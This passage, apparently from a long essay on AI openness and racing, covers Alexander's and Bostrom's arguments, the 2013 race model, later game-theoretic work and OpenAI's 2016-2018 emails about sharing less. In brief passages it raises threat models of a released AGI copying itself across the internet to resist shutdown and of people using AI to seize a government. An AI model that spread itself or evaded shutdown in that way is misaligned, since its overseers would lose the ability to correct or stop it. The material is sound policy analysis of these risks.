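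Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good "really is good". Alexander's example defines Dr. Good as careful, but every real laboratory claims to be careful. Hibbard conceded that open source might help a careless or malicious developer. He hoped that governments would detect secret projects by their computing use and their dealings with the world, and would shut them down. But governments that can do that can also inspect a company that keeps its code private, so his argument supports outside scrutiny more strongly than it supports giving everyone the code.

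Alexander's historical example was the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons after 1945 and, apart from bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly did not press its advantage. That monopoly lasted four years, and Alexander noted that the Russians had stolen the designs. A country that expects its rivals to catch up has a reason to behave well that a permanent monopolist would lack. The example also involves a government, and his bomb story began with people who were afraid of one, but his list of fears is mostly about companies that a government could restrain.

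*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an online essay from about a decade later, explains why its author abandoned Alexander's view that openness was bad because it would start a race that someone careless might win. The author came to worry more about the few people in charge of a secret project, who might use superhuman AI to take over the US government and later the world. They might also face milder temptations. For example, if they had made reckless decisions, they might fear being put on trial once they gave up power, and ask their AIs how to avoid it. This is a more believable route to tyranny than Alexander's picture of Google as a world government, because it requires only frightened people whose AIs give them very good advice.

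Alexander was right that extinction is worse than any of this, but a laboratory deciding whether to publish has to ask how much publishing changes the chance of each outcome. If careless developers are only a few months behind, secrecy delays a disaster by a few months. Alexander's own account suggests that they were close. After talking to people in the field, he had the impression that various Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected. He wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a risky attempt by Dr. Good to get ahead with the help of universities and the open-source community.

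### Whether a leaked algorithm would be enough

In Alexander's story, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, "sticks them in his supercomputer" and turns on the AI. Alexander assumes that knowledge of how to build AI is scarce and that Dr. Amoral already has the computer he needs. Sutskever told Musk much the same two months later. If they were right, publishing research to make ordinary people the equals of Google could also let a careless stranger end the world.

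Several people questioned this at the time. A commenter called Basium wrote under Alexander's essay that people working alone on AI had plenty of clever algorithms and code but not enough data. Basium was more interested in Altman's plan to ask Y Combinator's start-ups to share their data with OpenAI. Krakovna, who had noted how hard it is to rebuild a system from a paper, thought papers and data were safer to share than code. Hibbard thought the computing resources needed for human-level AI would keep it out of most people's reach.

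If that is so, the danger in publishing a method comes mainly from other organisations with large computers, some of which may be careless. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later post that cites Alexander, makes this narrower complaint. It argues that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible rival for it to race against, and that OpenAI's published results made it easier for further rivals to appear. DeepMind and OpenAI at least spent something on safety research, and the newcomers might not. This version of the objection doesn't assume that everyone could build a dangerous AI, or even that takeoff would be particularly hard.

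Krakovna thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both very bad, and wanted the leading companies to agree on what to share. She admitted it would be difficult to check what a company was really sharing, or to enforce either policy. Researchers also had strong incentives to release some code, because they wanted recognition and wanted others to be able to replicate their results.

Alexander's objection applies most strongly to developers that give away finished systems. Downloading a trained model's weights is much closer to flipping Dr. Amoral's switch than downloading a training method is. In 2016, Krakovna worried that an AGI released in full might copy itself across the internet and be very difficult to shut down. Alexander revised his view in 2026, by which time several companies were releasing weights.

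## When sharing helps and when it harms

Alexander had contrasted a world where sharing AI is safe with one where it is fatal, but he said less about the cases in between. Bostrom (2016) examined the question more methodically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, and he knew of no earlier academic work that addressed it directly. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, which issued the paper as a technical report. The journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017. The people he thanked for comments included Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind, the laboratory Musk feared most.

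Unless he specified otherwise, Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. He treated it as a matter of degree, since even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further, for example by putting webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow the research.

### The next few years

Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them brings some immediate benefit. Bostrom thought this benefit would be small because so much AI research was already public.

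Over a longer period, openness can weaken the incentive to do new research, because a firm that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it and may spend less on looking for the next one. Some incentives would remain, though. A company that gives away its software can still sell support for it, and a company that does its own research gets better at using other people's. Bostrom could not say whether a rule forcing every developer to be open would speed up progress or slow it down. He thought that a single laboratory choosing to be open, as OpenAI had, would probably speed it up, especially if it published basic theory and left commercial products to others. But he also cited an economic model in which charitable research drives out so much commercial research that the total falls.

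Bostrom thought faster AI progress would be good in the short and medium term. About 1.2 million people die on the roads every year, and self-driving cars might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He listed autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs as concerns but expected the economic gains to outweigh them. He concluded that, from a near-term perspective, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". His main reasons for caution concern much stronger systems, so they mostly don't apply for someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, like electricity or the web.

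### Losing the time to be careful

For those stronger systems, Bostrom considered the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever holds advanced AI uses it for the common good.

Openness might make advanced AI arrive sooner, which would give people less time to prepare and might leave safety research further behind. Safety researchers would probably share their work in any case, so a general move to openness would help them less than it helped everyone else. On the other hand, early superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom gave these effects little weight because he doubted that somewhat more openness would change the arrival date much.

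He was much more worried that sharing would narrow the gap between the leading developer and its rivals. If everybody has the same algorithms, or even the same code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more groups stay close behind the leader.

The makers of a finished system may need another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it, because the method depends on the details of the finished system. A developer with a two-year lead can take the six months, but one with a two-month lead can do so only by letting a less careful rival go first. A lead also matters if safety makes the AI worse at its job. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer well ahead of the others could accept that, perhaps using its lead to negotiate a worldwide agreement against the unsafe kind. Having more groups near the front also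 makes it more likely that one of them is careless, as Alexander had feared, and makes it harder for all of them to agree to wait.

This argument assumes less than Alexander's, which relied on a hard takeoff. It depends on whether the leader's lead is shorter than the time safety work takes. If rivals are two months behind and the work takes six months, the leader has a problem even if AI took forty years to reach that point. The argument does assume that the developer that goes second loses a great deal. If a rival's early launch only wins it some customers, the careful developer loses money but can still finish its tests.

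### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI was founded. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability *s*, and the winner then gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and everyone gets 0.

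A losing team gets 1 − *e* if the winner's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, so if *μ* is 10 the most skilful team usually wins anyway, and if *μ* is 0.5 a reckless team can beat a much more skilful one.

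The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

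Under the formula, sharing could raise the risk of disaster in some ways and lower it in others. With two teams, full enmity and a *μ* of 2, nobody cuts corners and there is no danger. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, but it falls back to zero if enmity among them drops to 0.4. Publishing code would probably add teams, and it might also lower *μ* by making them more alike, which increases the risk too. But Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, so a laboratory that gives its work away may also make its rivals less desperate to beat it.

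Later work supports the concern about the number of firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model, published the same year by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves those resources towards speed.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2:

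| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it will probably lose otherwise. When all the capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the team in second place could gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

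Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". In their model, knowing nothing is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, and with *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if everyone's capability is public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. This is awkward for a laboratory, which would have to judge how hostile its rivals are before deciding whether to tell them anything. Bostrom cited the model in a note to his paper on openness, as a reason that announcing what a system can do might worsen a race even if it doesn't help anyone build one.

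The result depends on some strong simplifications, several of which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged. One is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. In their model, a number called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. At zero the race is a coin toss, and as decisiveness grows the race approaches the one in the 2013 model. Public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness was high. In the case they plotted, it became riskier above a value of about 6, where a state half a point ahead wins about 95 per cent of the time.

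Secrecy can also cause harm, as it did in Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the 1950s missile race. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans might have hurried less if they had known Khrushchev was bluffing.

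Another simplification is that each team chooses its safety level once, whereas real companies can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. Each firm may be willing to go slowly for as long as the other does. But if new systems stay hidden inside a company until release, a firm can speed up for a while before its rival notices. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development and systems stay hidden for six months, the firm that speeds up gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race even if the hidden period is short. At intermediate levels of risk, they can keep to a safe pace only if the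 hidden period is short enough. When the risk is high enough, they can do so even if the hidden period is long.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore favoured openness about internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work within the companies. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, pointed out that questions of observing rivals and coordinating over time don't arise in the 2013 model. Laboratories make many decisions over several years, so the newer result seems closer to their situation, although it covers only two firms. There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to what their opponents had just done. An experimental game is very different from running a company, but both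 findings fit the idea that people in a race take risks because of their rivals as well as their own taste for risk.

### Who ends up with the power

Bostrom accepted Musk's main point that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He was less sure who would gain instead.

Bostrom thought that if computing power is the main obstacle, shared ideas mostly help those with the most hardware, so openness would keep influence over the future roughly in line with existing wealth and political power, including the power of governments. If the main obstacle is a missing idea, openness helps small groups. In a note, he supposed that building AI takes several key ideas, each of which a team has some chance of finding. In an invented example with five ideas, a large laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one and a lone researcher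 has 10 per cent. If everyone works in secret, the laboratory is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 3,125, times as likely to find all five. If the first four are public, it is only five times as likely to find the last. Someone working in a garage then has a real chance of finishing first, which could lead to the concentration of power that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

Bostrom also worried about a world in which nobody could settle global disputes. He called a world order with one decision-making body at the top a "singleton", which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Openness makes a singleton less likely. Without one, he thought, it might be impossible to stop somebody from releasing a cheap and deadly microbe. It would also be hard to stop the owners of digital workers from copying them until each earned barely enough to pay for its electricity, which would be terrible if such workers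 can suffer. His preference for fewer holders of AI assumes that they would coordinate for everybody's benefit, but a few powerful groups could also coordinate against everyone else.

He doubted that having many AIs would keep any one of them under control. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside us. If rival AIs did make us safer, a single developer might be better at building several of roughly equal strength.

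### Which things to share

Bostrom judged some kinds of openness differently from others, and thought the answer for science and code might change with time. If dangerous AI is decades away, anything published now will have spread by then anyway, so publishing it brings the short-term benefits without making the final race closer. A laboratory could share its work at first and stop later. Nuclear physicists did something similar. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, American, Soviet and German scientists published major findings about fission until around 1940, when the Americans began to conceal theirs because a bomb had started to look achievable.

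Bostrom thought that a firm commitment to share advanced AI would calm a race, since developers who expect to benefit even if they lose have less reason to cut corners. But openness that a laboratory plans to end, or can end at any time, gives its rivals no such assurance. He added that if opening up later is easier than closing, a laboratory that starts open also gives up a choice it could have kept.

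He thought data was similar to code, with the added problem of people's privacy. Many data sets also suit a single application and would do little for general research. He didn't treat trained weights as a separate category, although they later became central to arguments about openness.

To Bostrom, sharing safety methods seemed "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition may be hard to meet, since a technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product. He thought outsiders could be particularly helpful with safety, because developers find out quickly if a system doesn't work but can fool themselves for much longer about whether it is safe. Outsiders may also care more about the public interest than employees do. An exceptional laboratory might be better off without outsiders, but he warned that most groups probably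 think of themselves as exceptional.

He was more cautious about disclosing capabilities and forecasts. Disclosure would help society prepare and help governments see when to step in, perhaps by taking over a project, but it might also intensify the race. He generally welcomed openness about goals, plans and governance. Developers have less to fear from a rival's success if they can see that its aims are acceptable, and he suggested that they could reduce that fear further by owning shares in one another.

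### Whose future counts

Bostrom thought the overall verdict also depended on how much moral weight one gives future generations. Almost 1 per cent of the people alive today die each year. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, even a short delay would lead to many preventable deaths, so someone who cares mainly about existing people has a strong reason to want it soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would worry far more about human extinction, which would prevent those generations from existing, than about a delay of a few years.

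Even for people alive today, getting superintelligence earlier can justify only a limited amount of risk, because extinction would kill them too. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Getting it a year sooner would then save about 1 per cent of the people now alive, which wouldn't justify an extra extinction risk of more than about one percentage point.

Wide distribution gives existing people another reason to favour openness. A future civilisation might have such vast resources that a tiny share would be enough for anyone, while having no share would be a disaster. A self-interested person might therefore accept a more dangerous race if it made exclusion less likely. Bostrom thought this made a close race easier to defend from the standpoint of people alive today. But if the aim was to reduce the risk of extinction, he judged a close race harmful to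 efforts on both the control problem and the political problem.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing a piece of research lowers the chance that one group will monopolise AI by 0.2 and raises the chance of a major accident by 0.1. The harm from each outcome depends on how capable AI can become. If AI stops near human level, a monopoly might be a serious economic problem and an accident might be fairly easy to contain. If AI can go far beyond human level, a monopolist might rule the world and an accident might destroy it.

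| | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a monopoly | 10 | 100 |
| Loss from a catastrophe | 2 | 1,000 |
| Benefit of sharing (0.2 × loss from a monopoly) | 2 | 20 |
| Cost of sharing (0.1 × loss from a catastrophe) | 0.2 | 100 |
| Net value of sharing | +1.8 | −80 |

Sharing helps a little if the ceiling is low and does great harm if it is high. Let *p* be the probability of a high ceiling. The expected value of sharing is 1.8 × (1 − *p*) − 80 × *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1.8/81.8, or about 2.2 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that AI will stop near human level should therefore keep the research private. The threshold depends heavily on the invented losses. If the loss from a high-ceiling catastrophe were 300 instead of 1,000, the threshold would rise to about 15 per cent. If the loss were below 200, as it might be for someone who ignores future generations,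 sharing would be worthwhile at either ceiling.

Now suppose that few recipients of the research have enough compute to do anything dangerous with it, so sharing adds only 0.01 to the chance of a catastrophe. With a high ceiling, the benefit is still 20 but the expected harm falls to 10, so sharing has a net benefit of 10.

This assumes that a shortage of compute stops reckless people but not competitors of the would-be monopolist. In practice it may stop both. If it also reduced sharing's effect on monopoly from 0.2 to 0.05, the benefit would fall to 5, and sharing would be worth −5.

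A high ceiling doesn't settle the matter by itself. If it made both of the low-ceiling losses a hundred times larger, the net value would go from +1.8 to +180, and sharing would look even better. The sign changes in the example because the loss from a catastrophe grows much faster than the loss from a monopoly, and because sharing adds a good deal to the risk. How much it adds depends mainly on takeoff speed, the control problem and access to compute. Other beliefs matter too:

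| Belief about | What it affects | Sharing looks better if | Sharing looks worse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability ceiling | Both losses | AI stops near human level | AI goes far beyond it and a catastrophe could be final |
| Takeoff speed | Added risk of catastrophe | People have time to correct mistakes | Events move faster than people can respond |
| The control problem | Added risk of catastrophe | Tests on weak systems reveal the faults | The faults appear only in very strong systems |
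| Access to compute | Both probabilities | Careful rivals have enough and reckless ones don't | Many reckless people have enough |
| The leader's lead | Added risk of catastrophe | Rivals would soon catch up anyway | The leader would use its lead for safety work |
| Attack and defence | Added risk of catastrophe | Defenders can keep up with attackers | One attack can do vast damage |
| The likely monopolist | Loss from a monopoly | It would abuse its power | Courts and voters could restrain it |
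| Future generations | Loss from a catastrophe | They count for little | They count as much as living people |

Some of these beliefs are easier to test than others. For example, researchers have since measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, but such measurements cannot show where the ceiling is.

A high ceiling may not frighten developers into being careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect any developer's decision about whether to wait if it would hurt them all equally, whoever caused it. Fudenberg and Koh reached a more hopeful result. They found that a high enough risk rules out endless racing, partly because a firm that pauses can count on its rival wanting to avoid disaster too. But a high ceiling could also make winning more attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between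 countries. In that model, certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

The essays of 2015 and 2016 focused mainly on speed and control, with little discussion of how capable AI could become. Alexander assumed that AI would eventually surpass us. Even in the safe world of his Slate Star Codex essay, AI progresses slowly "from infrahuman to human to superhuman". In his long-term analysis, Bostrom also assumed that AI would reach or exceed human level, and considered how openness would affect its creation. Neither estimated the chance that AI would stop near human level. A reader who thought this very likely could accept their arguments about races and control and still want OpenAI to publish, but with the numbers in the example, that reader would have to be about 98 per cent sure.

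## The private plan to become less open, 2016 to 2018

Three weeks after the launch, Hassabis pressed OpenAI's leaders to respond to Alexander's argument. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk about the interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-sourcing AI. He wrote that open-sourcing was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

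Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within six minutes. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later, and five minutes after that Musk answered, "Yup". *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter of emails from public records, reproduces the chain, which contains no reply to Hassabis.

### Sharing the fruits but not the science

Sutskever summarised Alexander's worry in one sentence. If a hard takeoff happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware build the unsafe kind. He didn't dispute either condition or estimate how likely they were. By mentioning hardware, he narrowed the danger to the few people and organisations that could afford it. Alexander's Dr. Amoral also had a supercomputer, but Alexander had put little emphasis on it.

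Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Bostrom made a similar case for sharing early and stopping later, but he also warned that a laboratory does little to calm its rivals by being open if it plans to stop. OpenAI's rivals did not know that it planned to become less open. Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, and Sutskever had privately accepted much of his point.

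He then explained that he took the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI" once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". A laboratory that is open in this sense can keep its code, methods and weights secret, provided that people everywhere benefit from what it makes. Many people can use its products, but they depend on the laboratory to decide what to offer and to whom. Musk had wanted something broader in November 2015, when he suggested calling the laboratory Freemind to convey "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

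Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The previous month, Musk and Altman had told Levy that putting AI in everyone's hands was the best protection against Dr. Evil, but Sutskever didn't mention this. The omission may not mean much, since he was writing quickly to people who already knew the founding case. Still, he was the research director, and help with hiring was the only benefit of publishing he mentioned.

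Musk's "Yup" doesn't show how much of this he had considered. He was still worried about concentration of power. In April 2016, after a New York Times journalist asked him to respond to criticism from Zuckerberg, he told an aide that he and the others had created OpenAI to keep AI "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". His "Yup" is consistent with that concern if he thought that spreading the benefits of AI would also spread control of it.

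The public learned about the exchange in stages. OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's lines and Musk's answer on 5 March 2024, in response to a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission. Fortune (2024) reported them the next day. OpenAI used the exchange as evidence that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI. The main text of its post ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. By the end of 2024 the message that had prompted Sutskever's reply was also public, but with the sender's name blacked out. The Verge lists the chain, with Hassabis named, among the exhibits released on 1 May 2026 during the trial. Each side accused the other of seeking control at the trial, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

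### Brockman's answer to *Wired*

On 21 March 2016, eleven weeks after the exchange, Brockman sent Musk a draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker who had asked whether it would be accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that OpenAI would always do whatever was likely to benefit the world most, and that in the short term this meant giving its research away. In the longer term, he wrote, "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would give away all the benefits of its research in any case. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

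Brockman's statement was milder than Sutskever's email. Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open, while Brockman thought only that it might. Sutskever was content not to share the science at all, but Brockman's "not immediately" suggests a delay. Brockman also presented openness as the best thing for the world and didn't mention recruitment as a reason for it. Because he told a magazine that OpenAI might withhold something, the possibility was public, but outsiders couldn't know how firmly Sutskever, the research director, expected it to happen.

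Two months later, Google's policy staff wanted to talk to Brockman, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. According to the exhibits listed by The Verge, he told Musk he would reassure them, writing that OpenAI had no problem with others keeping things proprietary and that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". That remark is hard to reconcile with the tax application of the same year, in which OpenAI said it had no plans to develop commercial products. The message also suggests that Brockman saw openness as OpenAI's own strategy, which other laboratories had no obligation to follow.

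### From ideas to computers

In February 2016 Musk thought that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Sutskever replied that human-level AI needed several more advances, in areas such as learning without labelled examples and applying old lessons to new tasks. He thought ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers, which had to be true if a small laboratory was to catch Google by hiring well. He said computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell.

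OpenAI's budget reflected this view. Altman told Musk that month that he would need more money than planned because of salaries and how fast Musk wanted to grow. OpenAI could get some of its computing power from well-wishers. Musk asked the head of the chip maker Nvidia for an early unit of a new supercomputer, and by August Altman had negotiated a donation of $50 million of computing over three years.

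Sutskever's views had changed by 12 June 2017, when he sent Musk and Brockman the first of a series of fortnightly updates. He explained that a laboratory can use computers either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he thought that 95 per cent of progress came from the second. Until recently, a large cluster had only let a laboratory run more experiments, not much larger ones, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips that train neural networks. They could now run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in about the same time.

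OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a strategy video game normally played by two teams of five. Each experiment took more than a thousand processor cores, even though it covered only a one-on-one version of the game and used extremely small neural networks. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk told him to find the cheapest way to ensure that compute was "not a constraint".

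A month later Sutskever sent a longer argument, which OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that neural networks, among the earliest ideas in AI, had been right all along but had needed modern hardware. Most breakthroughs had come from models that took between seven and ten days to train. He argued that researchers lose track of what they are doing if they have to wait much longer, and build a bigger model if training finishes sooner, so the speed of the hardware determines what they can discover. He still thought that several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware, much as physicists with a big enough particle accelerator would work out how the universe behaves.

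Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips that the start-up Cerebras was designing. He thought that with enough money OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

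Altman had told Levy he hoped that many AIs would keep each other in check, but an overwhelming hardware advantage would make OpenAI's AI much more capable than everyone else's. It would also make OpenAI the laboratory most likely to end up with sole possession of AGI, the outcome its founders had set out to prevent.

He also expected progress to be sudden. He wrote that within as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much compute that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, which would take another two to four years to find. That isn't quite a hard takeoff, since AGI in OpenAI's sense need not be superhuman, but it would leave outsiders little time to respond. His other forecasts were unreliable. For example, he thought that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, which didn't happen. He also had a reason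 to sound optimistic, because he was writing to the man he hoped would pay for the hardware.

The emails from 2017 don't fully match OpenAI's later account of that year. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that it had realised early in 2017 that AGI would need vast quantities of compute and billions of dollars a year. In July 2017, Sutskever expected the next year's GPUs to cost $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run. He thought that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware in total, though he said that spending would have to grow exponentially. Musk told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately", but not until December 2018. Still, both the post and the emails show that OpenAI's leaders came to believe in 2017 that they needed much more money than they had expected, which eventually led to the for-profit company of 2019.

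### Helping Google for free

On 20 July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run over obstacles. DeepMind's papers acknowledged this. He listed it as part of the week's progress, as most scientists would, since a method that others use probably works. But DeepMind was the rival that OpenAI's founders most wanted to stop from reaching AGI first.

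The next day Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit research laboratory until the end of 2017, in 2018 become a for-profit company working on research and hardware, and later become a government project, for which he wrote "when: ??" instead of a date.

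Musk probably wanted to change OpenAI's non-profit structure, since he and Brockman had discussed eight days earlier whether it was still the right one. He may not have been talking about publishing. But his worry makes most sense if OpenAI expected to have something worth stealing, because a foreign government doesn't need spies to obtain a paper that anyone can download. Brockman's last stage also implies secrecy, because a government that took over an AGI project would be unlikely to publish how it worked.

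The founders still worried about concentration of power, but by 2017 they were trying to prevent it through votes and board seats rather than by giving the technology away, as they had hoped to do in 2015. When they negotiated over a for-profit company that summer, Musk sought majority ownership and initial control. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him that this gave him a path to absolute control of AGI, and that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wanted a structure in which nobody could become a dictator. They did not suggest that OpenAI publish how to build AGI so that controlling the company would matter less.

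Musk ended the discussions within minutes, and by the new year he thought OpenAI was losing. On 31 January 2018 Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, sent him figures for a leading AI conference, to which Google had submitted 83 papers and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

In his reply, Brockman defended OpenAI's record by saying that it did not encourage people to write papers and so did not try to increase the number accepted. At its launch, OpenAI had promised to encourage them to. Brockman may have meant only that he valued working systems above conference papers, since a laboratory can release code without writing a paper. In the same email he listed what OpenAI had to do to keep "the moral high ground", which he called its biggest tool. One item was to "be perceived" as providing public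 goods to researchers and keeping others "honest and open via leading by example".

Karpathy sent Musk a different argument that night. He strongly suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and might even be enough, because the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. A large company could copy a published idea almost immediately, but the idea was "inert" without the scale to make it "scary". If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept doing research in the open, he wrote, it "might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google "for free".

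Sutskever had argued in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open because publishing might one day help somebody reckless build an unsafe AI. Karpathy's argument assumes only that Google has far more compute than anyone else and that Google winning would be bad, which the founders had believed from the beginning. It doesn't depend on a hard takeoff or a control problem. If both assumptions are true, publishing increases the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom had reached much the same view of a world in which computing power is the main obstacle.

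Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research, rather than making OpenAI more secretive. He worked for Tesla and was writing to its chief executive, which may have influenced his opinion that Tesla was the most promising option. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right", but they didn't pursue the merger, and Musk left the board in February. None of the released emails shows Brockman or Sutskever agreeing that openness helped Google.

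After many of the emails came out in 2024, Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher at DeepMind, called most of their content about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said that DeepMind's staff were simply scientists, and accused Musk and OpenAI's leaders of abusing DeepMind's openness towards them. The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared about DeepMind, but not of whether those fears were justified.

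### The Charter of April 2018

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk had replied that it sounded fine. The sentence on publishing was the same in the draft and the final version. Four parts of the Charter relate to how much OpenAI would share.

In the "Broadly distributed benefits" section of its Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". This follows Sutskever's reading of the name, because OpenAI promised to share the benefits. Avoiding harm and avoiding concentrated power can conflict, since giving AGI to everyone might enable harmful uses and withholding it might concentrate power. The Charter has no rule for choosing between these aims, and the word "unduly" allows for some concentration.

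In the section on long-term safety, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would mean one fewer team in the race and less enmity between the rest. But OpenAI would be sharing its work with one trusted project of its own choosing rather than with the world.

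In the next section of the Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge" of AI capabilities because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. This gave it a reason to keep its advances to itself even if they were not dangerous, because staying at the front is harder when everyone can copy your work. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion in the Charter.

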